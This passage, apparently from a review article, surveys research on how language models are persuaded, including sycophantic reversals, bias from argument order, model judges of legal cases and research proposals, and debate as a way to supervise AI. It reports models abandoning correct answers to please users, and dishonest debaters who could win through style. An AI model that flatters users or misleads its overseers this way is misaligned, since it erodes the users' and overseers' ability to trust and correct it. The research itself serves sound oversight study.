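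The apparent source of a suggestion affects both parts of the rule. When the suggestion came from a software tool rather than a user, the push was stronger and every model gave less weight to its earlier odds, with Gemma-4-E4B giving them none. Wording also mattered. A user who reported a calculator's result was more persuasive than one who said they believed the answer, even though both gave the same number.

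A wrong suggestion can help or harm a model, depending on how well the model solves the problem alone. On problems that models almost never solved alone, a wrong answer close to the correct one raised their success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because it gave them a good starting point. On problems they usually solved, it lowered their success rate from 76.3% to 22.4%.

The rule also helps explain how a model can adopt an answer it rejects when asked to check it. Kawada and Kellis add the model's own verdict to the push, multiplied by a factor that measures how much the model uses that verdict. For arithmetic suggestions from users, the factor was between 0.23 and 0.57. If a model considers a suggestion ten times as likely to be wrong as right, the verdict reduces the log-odds of adopting it by only about 0.5 to 1.3. The total push was between 7 and 36, so the model could still adopt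 a suggestion it judged to be wrong.

A large push can be rational, because a source that names one number out of a thousand gives more information than one that chooses between two. If the source is right 80% of the time and its errors are spread evenly, a push of about 8.3 would be justified. The lower end of the measured range is therefore defensible, but the upper end is far too high.

On scientific problems, too, models adopted wrong answers that they had rejected when they could show their working. They adopted more than 80% of these answers in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. Rejecting an answer did make models less likely to adopt it when the task was to write the complementary strand of a DNA sequence in reverse, where a model can check an answer one letter at a time.

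### The same estimate with different weight

A model's current estimate doesn't show how much evidence it would take to change it. For a coin with an unknown bias, an ideal observer who has seen *h* heads in *n* tosses, and had no earlier expectation, puts the chance of heads at

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

One head in two coin tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimated 50% chance of heads. One more head raises the first estimate to 60% but the second only to 51%. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the estimate a belief's content. The belief's weight is the number of new observations it is worth.

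To measure how much weight models give to an earlier belief, researchers showed nine open-weight models either a written sequence of 64 coin tosses or just the totals, followed by 16 new tosses. They varied the share of heads in both sets and measured how much the final estimate changed with each. If the estimate changes twice as much with the old share as with the new one, the model is giving the old belief the weight of 32 tosses, twice the 16 new ones. The correct weight is 64 in both versions, because the totals contain everything in the sequence that matters for the estimate.

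The models gave the sequence a weight of 20 to 53 tosses, and the totals a weight of 9 to 151. Suppose a receiver starts with an estimate of 50% heads and then sees 16 new tosses, 75% of them heads. At the correct weight, its estimate should rise to about 55%. At a weight of 9 it would rise to 66%, and at 151 only to 52%. The weight also changed with the wording of the question. Qwen3.5-397B gave the same totals a weight of 9 when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and 25 when asked for the chance that the next toss would be heads.

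Coin tosses are much simpler than arguments, and nobody was trying to persuade the models. But the result shows a problem for persuasion tests, because two models can report the same probability before an argument and respond very differently to it, even if they understand it equally well. Testers can detect this by giving each model the same amount of neutral new evidence and measuring how far its probability moves.

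### Size

Within a model family, larger models often resist wrong arguments better. In *Who Flips?*, Qwen3.5 models abandoned 64.3% of their right answers at 4 billion parameters, 39.3% at 9 billion and 17.5% at 35 billion. Huang and colleagues found that 82.5% of the belief changes in Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest of their six models, came on the first persuasive turn. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. Results from one-sided persuasion may not carry over to a judge who hears both sides, however.

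Across model families, size is a poor guide to how easily a model is persuaded. Llama-3.3-70B abandoned 75.8% of its right answers, nearly twice the share that Qwen3.5-9B did. Even models of the same size and family can differ. On word problems, Llama-3.1-70B adopted a suggested answer about 35,000 times and Llama-3.3-70B about 25,000 times. In the 13-assistant study, Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored users less than the larger Claude Opus 4.6. In the coin experiment, the largest models were no closer to the correct weight than the smallest.

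A model's resistance also varies by task. Kawada and Kellis fitted their rule separately to each combination of model and task. Depending on the factor, 49–80% of the variation came from the combination rather than from the model or the task alone. On word problems, Llama-3.3-70B kept its own answer nearly as often as it adopted a suggested one, but on logic puzzles it almost always adopted faulty suggestions. *Who Flips?* found a strong effect of the receiver on a single exam, so models may rank differently elsewhere.

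### Confidence

A model seems less likely to change an answer it is more confident in. Huang and Zhang found that models changed an answer less often when they had given it consistently, and in *Who Flips?*, hedged first answers were easier to overturn. Kawada and Kellis's rule predicts this, since a receiver with stronger prior odds needs a stronger push to change its answer.

In the experiment by Laustsen and colleagues, however, the models with the most consistent labels tended to be the easiest to influence (a rank correlation of 0.61 over twelve combinations of model and task). Gemma 3 27B labelled about 98% of the sarcasm texts the same way every time, but was the most easily influenced of the four largest models.

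Consistency may be a poor measure of confidence here. Gemma always gave one particular label to 92% of the sarcasm texts, although the two true labels were almost evenly split. It was probably repeating a default answer rather than recognising sarcasm, so it would have good reason to change its answer in response to another model. Peer influence improved accuracy most on this task, where the models had initially favoured one label most strongly.

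Huang and colleagues found that models also became easier to persuade when they had to state their confidence. Stated confidence usually fell before the answer changed, so it may still work as a warning sign. A tester who uses it should include a condition that doesn't ask for confidence.

### Reasoning

Reasoning before answering usually makes a model slightly harder to persuade of a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues compared models with their reasoning mode on and off, using questions the models had first answered correctly. Reasoning reduced successful persuasion by an average of 3.4 points when the persuader sent only its message, and by 10.4 points when it also sent its own reasoning. Nikeghbal and colleagues switched reasoning off in all seven models they tested, so the persuasion rates they report may be too high for models that people normally use with reasoning on.

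The benefit seems to depend on how the model uses the extra space. Gemma-4-31B resisted wrong suggestions on scientific problems better when it did more working, and Li and colleagues found something similar with coin tosses. When three models wrote out the old and new totals before answering, they gave 64 earlier tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether they had seen the full sequence or only the totals. But they also relied on a written total even when they had miscounted, so the mistake carried over into the answer.

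## When two advocates argue before a model

A model that hears only one side can agree without assessing the argument, but a model judging between two sides can't agree with both. The better argument then wins reliably only if the model compares the two. Oisin Suttle, a legal scholar, and David Lillis, a computer scientist, studied this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, where language models argued real court cases before other models.

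### Fifteen cases that divided the courts

Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one experienced judge had dissented in each case, so both sides presumably had good arguments, and no verdict counted as the right one.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. For each case, each model wrote ten arguments of up to 300 words, five for each party, from a summary of the facts and the central legal question. It wrote ten more with the help of a second summary, of the arguments made in the real case.

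In each trial, a judge read the facts, the question and one argument for each party, written by different advocates, and named the winner. The 20 judges were mostly the same models at two levels of reasoning, and each decided about 1,200 trials. Advocates represented randomly assigned parties, so none had systematically stronger cases to argue.

### From win rates to persuadability

Without right answers there are no correction or misleading rates to calculate. Suttle and Lillis instead measured how far the verdict depended on which model had written the arguments. If a judge took no notice of the arguments, every advocate would win about half its trials. For two advocates who won *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* trials against each other, the judge's pairwise persuadability is

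$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, the score is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25, which is how far the winner's 75% is above an even split. The score can range from 0 to 0.5.

Population persuadability is the sum of the differences in wins across all six pairings of the four advocates, divided by twice the total number of trials. Suppose each pair meets 100 times and the more successful advocates win 75, 65, 60, 60, 55 and 51 trials. The differences add up to 132, and 132/1,200 is 0.11, so the more successful advocate wins 61% of trials on average.

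The real scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means average win rates of 58% to 70%. GPT-5.1 was usually the strongest advocate and GPT-4o the weakest. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% of trials before the least persuadable judge and 90% before the most persuadable.

Chance inflates the population scores a little, because the formula counts a lead in either direction as persuasion. With about 100 trials per pairing, a judge that chose at random would score about 0.04 rather than zero, which is half the lowest score in the experiment.

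We would want a judge that listens to give the stronger advocate some advantage. But with the most persuadable model, the choice of advocate mattered far more than the merits of the case. Suttle and Lillis think that how much of this advantage a justice system should tolerate is a political question. They didn't test the same arguments on human judges, who may be persuadable too.

### Why an undiscerning judge can look steady

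GPT-5 nano, a small model that ran here with minimal reasoning, had the lowest population persuadability. It may have had firm views about the cases, or it may have been unable to tell good arguments from bad, so that no advocate had an advantage.

Suppose a judge gives a tenant a 25% chance of deserving to win (−1.10 logits), and every argument, good or bad, moves the judge 3 logits towards the party making it. If only the tenant argues, the tenant's chance rises to 87%. If the landlord argues too, the two arguments cancel out and the chance returns to 25%, whichever party has the better advocate. A more discerning judge might move 3 logits for a good argument and 1 for a poor one. With both parties arguing, this judge would put the tenant's chance at 71% if the tenant has the better advocate and 4% if the landlord does. The two-sided measure therefore makes the discerning judge look impressionable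 and the first judge look independent, even though good and bad arguments sway the first judge equally.

A one-sided test can distinguish an independent judge from an undiscerning one. Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide the cases from the facts alone, and then showed it an argument by GPT-5.1 for the party it had ruled against. They tested this both with the argument in a fresh prompt and with the argument as a user's reply below the judge's earlier answer. They also reran the two-sided trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. The table gives percentages for eight of the 20 judges. Its first column uses the arguments the advocates wrote without help from the real case.

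| Judge | Stronger advocate wins (widest gap) | Reversed order changes verdict | One argument changes verdict, fresh prompt | One argument changes verdict, after own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67 | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 18 | 11 | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 76 | 23 | 29 | 88 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 82 | 26 | 93 | 69 |
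| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 90 | 16 | 76 | 59 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72 | 35 | 75 | 90 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63 | 58 | 82 | 77 |

(Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last three columns, because Google had withdrawn the older model. The first three rows show each model at its higher reasoning setting.)

A single unopposed argument changed 17% of GPT-5.1's verdicts and 75% of Mistral Small's, although the two models look equally persuadable when both sides argue. GPT-5.1 seems to rely on its own analysis of the case, while Mistral Small is probably swayed by both sides. GPT-5 nano probably is too, since it gave the stronger advocate the smallest edge and unopposed arguments changed 82% of its verdicts. Some of those verdicts would have changed anyway, because GPT-5 nano gave its usual verdict only 72% of the time when it decided the same case repeatedly without arguments.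 But that instability is too small to account for the 82%.

A high score isn't necessarily a bad sign. DeepSeek-V3.1 yielded easily to a single argument, but when given two, it almost always chose GPT-5.1's over GPT-4o's, and reversing their order seldom changed its choice. It was evidently responding to some difference between the arguments, though not necessarily a difference in quality.

In the one-sided test, the large closed models resisted persuasion far better than the small ones, consistent with earlier research on model size. In the two-sided test, this pattern didn't hold, and several small models were more persuadable when they reasoned than when they didn't. That would make sense if reasoning helps a small model see which argument is stronger, but only one of these differences was statistically significant.

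### When the order of the arguments decides

If a different party wins when the two swap places, the judge has chosen the same position both times. This happened in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58% for GPT-5 nano, with the other judges in between.

A judge can do this without generally preferring one position. GPT-5 nano chose the party listed first 51% of the time, so its preferences for first and second place nearly balanced out. Deciding by coin flip would have changed 50% of the verdicts. By contrast, Mistral Small chose the first party only 35% of the time. In the figures that Suttle and Lillis report, seven of the 20 judges had a statistically significant preference for one position, and five of those seven favored the party listed second.

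Some verdicts would have changed even in the original order, since models don't always give the same answer twice. To account for this, the researchers checked how consistently each judge had decided the cases without any arguments. They conclude that reversing the order changed almost every judge's verdicts substantially more than this inconsistency would have.

Their comparison makes the order effect look larger than it is. If a judge gives its usual verdict in a share *q* of runs, two runs of the same case differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is always at least 1 − *q* and can be nearly twice as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average *q* of 92% across the cases, so between 8% and 15% of its verdicts should differ from one run to the next. Reversing the order changed 11%, which repetition alone could explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average *q* of 97%, so only 3–6% of its verdicts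 should differ, but reversing the order changed 18%. Order clearly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts, but it may not have affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's. To find out, a tester would have to repeat each trial in the same order, because a judge may be less certain after hearing two good opposing arguments than when given only the bare facts.

### Claude and its own earlier verdict

All four Claude judges changed their verdicts much more often when they could see their own earlier answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate rose from 11% to 55% at the higher reasoning setting and from 18% to 66% at the lower one. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it rose from 44% to 75% with reasoning and from 29% to 88% without. Suttle and Lillis had expected the opposite, because an earlier answer can anchor a judge. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B did change their verdicts less often, as expected.

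The researchers blame sycophancy. The user's arguments against Claude's earlier answer, rather than the answer itself, probably weakened its resistance. The fresh prompt included neither, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Kim and Khashabi similarly found that most models gave way more often to a user's objection than to the same reasoning in a side-by-side comparison.

Claude Haiku 4.5's result is surprising because, in the study of 13 assistants, it sided with users less than any other model and rarely changed sides on contested topics such as abortion. Its training may have taught it to avoid taking sides in political disputes without making it firmer in general.

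A model judging between two advocates has no single user to agree with, so this kind of deference is unlikely to affect its verdict. This is an advantage over asking a model to review an objection to its own work.

### Did the better arguments win?

GPT-5.1's success alone doesn't show that its arguments were better. Suttle and Lillis treat the advocate's identity as a stand-in for quality, then try to find out what the winning advocates did differently.

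If GPT-4o lost because it missed the best legal points, a summary of the real arguments should have helped it catch up and lowered persuadability. Persuadability did fall for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount.

A more direct test had an advocate argue against itself, with the real arguments available to only one side. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each did this before four judges, and the side with the real arguments won more often in all eight comparisons. The gains were small. That side won an average of 61% of trials with GPT-4o and 54% with GPT-5.1, and only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own. If the comparisons were independent, all eight would favor that side by luck once in 256 times, but the four judges probably read many of the same arguments, so a few unusually good ones could have swayed them all.

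So the legal points matter somewhat. The rest of GPT-5.1's advantage wasn't necessarily rhetoric, because the researchers count an argument's logical structure as part of its presentation. An advocate that makes the same point but properly explains why it follows has argued better, and this experiment can't distinguish this better reasoning from a more polished style.

Persuadability was higher in the American cases than in the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, which is also weak evidence that models respond to legal content. Models probably know more about American law, so if they respond to substance, the advocate should matter more in the American cases. But with five cases per country, the difference could easily come from the particular cases.

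The effect of making more points varied by judge. All four Qwen judges, along with GPT-5 nano at its higher reasoning setting, favoured the advocate who made more points. Gemini 3 Pro favoured the advocate who made fewer, choosing that side 55–57% of the time, and GPT-5.1 leaned the same way at its lower reasoning setting. Arguments were limited to 300 words, so an advocate who made more points had fewer words for each. The counts are unreliable, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the counting, and when two research assistants counted the points in 50 arguments, they agreed on only one.

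Arguments that relied mainly on the wording of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. This could be because the judges prefer arguments from wording. It is at least as likely that advocates argue from a law's purpose when its wording is against them, and lose because their position was already weak.

### What two law graduates thought

Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments. The two arguments in each pair came from different advocates for the same party in the same case, and the graduates chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. The table shows how often they chose each advocate's argument, in per cent.

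| Advocate | First graduate | Second graduate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.6 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.7 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.4 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3 | 47.8 |

Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the model judges did. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The researchers infer that the judges respond to some features the graduates didn't consider important.

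That is plausible, but two people are a weak standard. The graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, or 56%, when guessing would have given about 50%. Each percentage in the table comes from 90 comparisons and has a standard error of about 5 points, so the second graduate's bottom three are effectively tied. The graduates also compared two arguments for the same party, which is a more direct comparison of the writing, while the models weighed opposing arguments and the merits of the case together. The graduates had to predict what would persuade a judge, so they were rating persuasiveness rather than soundness.

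More raters would help, because individual disagreements can cancel out. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, 3,234 raters agreed little about individual pairs of debate excerpts (0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the overall rankings from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters were nearly identical. The study also compared the raters' overall ranking with one meant to reflect the quality of the arguments.

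### Debates that end when someone gives in

Robinson, Williams and colleagues staged 192 debates about the role of the British government in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium). Each model debated alone, as a team of specialised agents, and as a team that could also look up arguments in a database.

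The debates followed formal rules. A debater could make a claim, ask for a reason, give one, question a statement, concede the opponent's point or retract a claim. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. If neither debater did so within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a student took part, the debate was a draw.

Robinson and colleagues then ranked the 22 debaters twice, by who had won the debates and by whose excerpts the raters found more persuasive. Both rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater *i* a strength θ such that

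$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

Beating a strong opponent raises a debater's strength more than beating a weak one. The nine model versions took the top nine places in the raters' ranking. In the ranking by wins, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. The GPT-4o team with the database was first in the raters' ranking but thirteenth by wins, while GPT-4o alone was third and fourth. The two rankings put 38% of pairs of debaters in opposite orders, compared with about half if the rankings were unrelated.

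The researchers call the ranking by wins "logical" and conclude that fluent models argue less rigorously than they seem to. This conclusion is too strong, because no neutral referee checked anybody's logic. As the researchers acknowledge, each model debater judged for itself whether it had conceded. Conceding means changing an answer, and earlier experiments showed how readily some models do that without a good reason. A model could therefore lose because it conceded too readily, while a student with weak arguments could get at least a draw by refusing to concede.

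The ranking is also uncertain because of how the debates were scheduled. Only 36 of them set a student against a model, and Mistral Medium, which came second, was the only model that never faced a student. The study does show that winning a debate is different from impressing its readers. Someone would have to check the arguments directly to show that the readers overlooked bad logic.

### Models as judges of research proposals

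Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) put more effort into obtaining reliable expert judgements for *TASTE*. In their test, a model reads two AI safety research proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. There are no advocates, but each proposal includes an argument for its own value, and, as with the legal cases, there is no answer key.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers reading each one. They scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. When Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements a researcher made with strong confidence after discussion, agreement with researchers outside that discussion rose to 68%.

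Judgements need to be compared with those of outsiders because people who have just talked to each other may agree for that reason alone, like the debating agents in the study by Batra and colleagues. Discussion didn't improve agreement with outsiders overall, which was 53% before it and 49% after. Among confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with 65 to 76 comparisons in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Confidence seems to have been a better guide than discussion to which judgements others would share.

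The final test consists of 92 pairs in which one confident researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with those preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and the other models' results were consistent with guessing.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time if every pair were independent. The range is wider than that because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so Fable 5's score is only just distinguishable from chance. The score's rise from 48% to 60% as the model put more effort into reasoning is more convincing. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers also seems too large to be luck.

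Here too, swapping the order of the two proposals moved the models' stated probabilities, by up to 25 percentage points, and the models that moved most tended to score worst. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders, so a preference for the first or second proposal can't directly explain the low scores. A large shift may instead mean that a model can barely tell which proposal is better, as seemed to be true of GPT-5 nano in the legal cases.

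The models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted a proposal. They had the same instruction as the researchers, not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations relied mainly on it 42% of the time. Removing the question raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them. This resembles the earlier finding that models follow text that looks relevant to the question, whatever its other merits.

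The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and pointed out that Fable 5 wrote relatively little reasoning and couldn't search the web. With more time, both might have judged differently.

Models can also go wrong by approving nearly everything, which a forced choice between two proposals would hide. *SoundnessBench* (2026) has models judge the soundness of machine-learning proposals one at a time, and compares their answers with those of experts who read the same proposals. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.3-70B recognised all of the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt, it recognised 74.4% of the sound proposals and 55.6% of the unsound ones. Most of the problem with the ordinary prompt was leniency, and the harsher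 prompt revealed a moderate ability to tell sound proposals from unsound ones.

Predicting what experts prefer is different from being right, because a proposal that looks good on paper can disappoint when someone carries it out. *rTaste* (2026) had models propose small experiments based on new papers, predict the outcomes and choose among their own proposals. The models were better at proposing experiments than at judging them, so a model with good research ideas may still judge proposals poorly.

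## Debate as a way to supervise AI

The legal advocates argued cases without an agreed answer, so nobody could say how often the judges were right. Researchers testing debate as a way to supervise AI mostly use questions with known answers and hide those answers from the judge. They can then measure whether hearing two opposing sides helps the judge answer correctly more often.

### The protocol and its premise

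The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. Two AI debaters see the same question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards winning, and one model can play both sides. The trained model can then answer questions without a debate.

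Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater gives only the strongest reply to the last statement, so a short debate can settle a question even if the full case would be too long for the judge to read.

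The method assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar has to defend everything they say and can be refuted by a single flaw. Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test by experiment, since it may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

Counting prime numbers shows why the premise is plausible. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but Alice also has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and these must add up to 78,500. At least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half and gives counts for each part, and after about 20 rounds the dispute is about a single number. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and check whether one number is prime.

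Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge limited to fast computations can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which experts believe is much larger.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two players took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The truthful player won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge made any mistake, so having to commit to a claim made it harder for the liar to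 win.

Neither player could fake a pixel, which is a big advantage over debates in words. The proposal also assumes the debaters are about equally capable, because a much stronger liar might tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute.

### How style can cancel the advantage of truth

A simple model shows when persuasion would undermine debate. Suppose the truthful side's argument is better by an amount *q*, the liar's style is better by an amount *s*, and the judge gives style a weight *w*. The judge's comparison also includes random error with a standard deviation of σ. The probability that the truthful side wins is then

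$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{q - w s}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. Let *q*, *s* and σ all be 1. A judge who ignores style (*w* = 0) picks the truthful side 84% of the time. With a weight of 0.5 this falls to 69%, and with a weight of 1 it falls to 50%, no better than guessing. With a weight of 1.5 the liar wins 69% of the time.

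If both sides are equally good stylists, the difference in style, *s*, is zero, and the truthful side wins 84% of the time, however much the judge cares about style. If more rhetoric from both sides confused the judge enough to double σ, the truthful side would still win 69% of the time. Skilled debaters may also be better at finding evidence, which helps the side with more evidence to find. But equal skill could favour the liar if the false answer is easier to present attractively, for example because the truth is more complicated.

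The win rate of the true answer also determines what debaters learn in training. If a debater can choose which answer to defend, training rewards it for choosing the true one as long as the truth wins more than half the time. At 50% training favors neither answer, and below 50% it rewards lying.

The truth may have little advantage when the judge knows least, which is when debate is most needed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true or false claims in conversations with people. Both were equally persuasive when people had little confidence in their own answer. False claims did relatively worse when people were already confident of the truth. But unlike a debate, these conversations had no opponent who could expose a falsehood.

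### Two studies from 2024

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations came from the story. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer was right in half the cases. The table shows the percentage of questions the judge answered correctly.

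| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story itself. Debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between guessing and reading the story.

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters and advisers more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to win. This made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. The drop in consultancy is almost unavoidable, because advisers argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who was always persuaded would be right only half the time. In debates both sides became more persuasive, but the truthful side gained more, which means that *q* grew faster than *ws* in the model above.

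The verified quotations may explain much of the benefit. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a story that the judge couldn't check. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that in Khan and colleagues' results, quotations alone helped judges more than quotations with arguments. Debate may have helped mainly by giving the judge evidence from a text it couldn't see. The debaters also had to be capable enough to do this. An earlier study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), found that debates between skilled people helped judges on this kind of question, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not.

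Kenton and colleagues therefore included tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They used nine tasks in all, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Debate compared less favourably with the judge's unaided answers. On text questions without hidden information, GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037), while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, both did worse with debate.

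Consultancy is easy to beat when the adviser has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right on 84% of the text questions without hidden information, so a judge that always agreed with the adviser would be 84% accurate but never catch an error. Judges did mostly agree. They were much better at noticing a wrong choice when a second debater opposed it, but they also rejected more right ones.

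The researchers read 24 debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly, half of them about formal logic. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw. Pointing out a lie doesn't help if the judge can't follow the explanation. In the other 12 debates, which were about common misconceptions, the most common problem was an ambiguous question that the liar could interpret to suit its case.

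### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tried to find out why debate helps in some settings and not in others. A stronger model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, which is the same model in a different role, decides whether it agrees with the solution. Both argue for their positions over two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. No information is hidden, and neither side is assigned to lie. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The answers to all 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles could be checked automatically.

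Accuracy would have been a misleading measure, because a judge that approves everything looks good when most solutions are right. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead. For each verdict, "right" and "wrong", they calculated

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is the share of such verdicts that are correct and *R* is the share of such solutions that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41, because it scores 0.82 on right solutions and zero on wrong ones.

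The first number column of the table shows the gain in macro-F1, on a 100-point scale, when debate replaces consultancy. The last two columns show the percentage of correct verdicts for which the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (puzzles) | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
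| Claude Opus 4.6 (puzzles) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges. The gain for Qwen3.5-35B shrank to 7.3 points when the judge's instructions were simplified, because the judge then did better in consultancy too. In all three pairings, the judge approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones hardly more often. The drop in wrong approvals matters for training because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

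Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the results can't show whether each is necessary. The first almost follows from logic alone, since a judge has little to learn from a critic that is no better than itself. In all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage isn't enough.

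In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so the critic's own verdict would have been about as useful as the judge's. A judge adds something only if it can catch a mistaken or dishonest critic, and these critics had no instructions to deceive. gpt-oss-20B's infrequent checking did little harm here but would be dangerous with a dishonest critic.

The critic's opening statement provided almost all of the benefit. Adding rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings. The number of rounds also made no difference in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. In the programming tests, replacing the critic with a second adviser who defended the proposer's side didn't produce the same gain, so the gain there didn't come simply from using more computation.

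### People and models as judges

Studies with human judges have given more consistent results, but the gains are modest. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, whereas consultancy reduced it by 1.3%. After debate, model judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

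*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people with models as judges on 100 questions about little-known science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Each question had one true and one false answer. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question, and each judge answered before and after reading the debate. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

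| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
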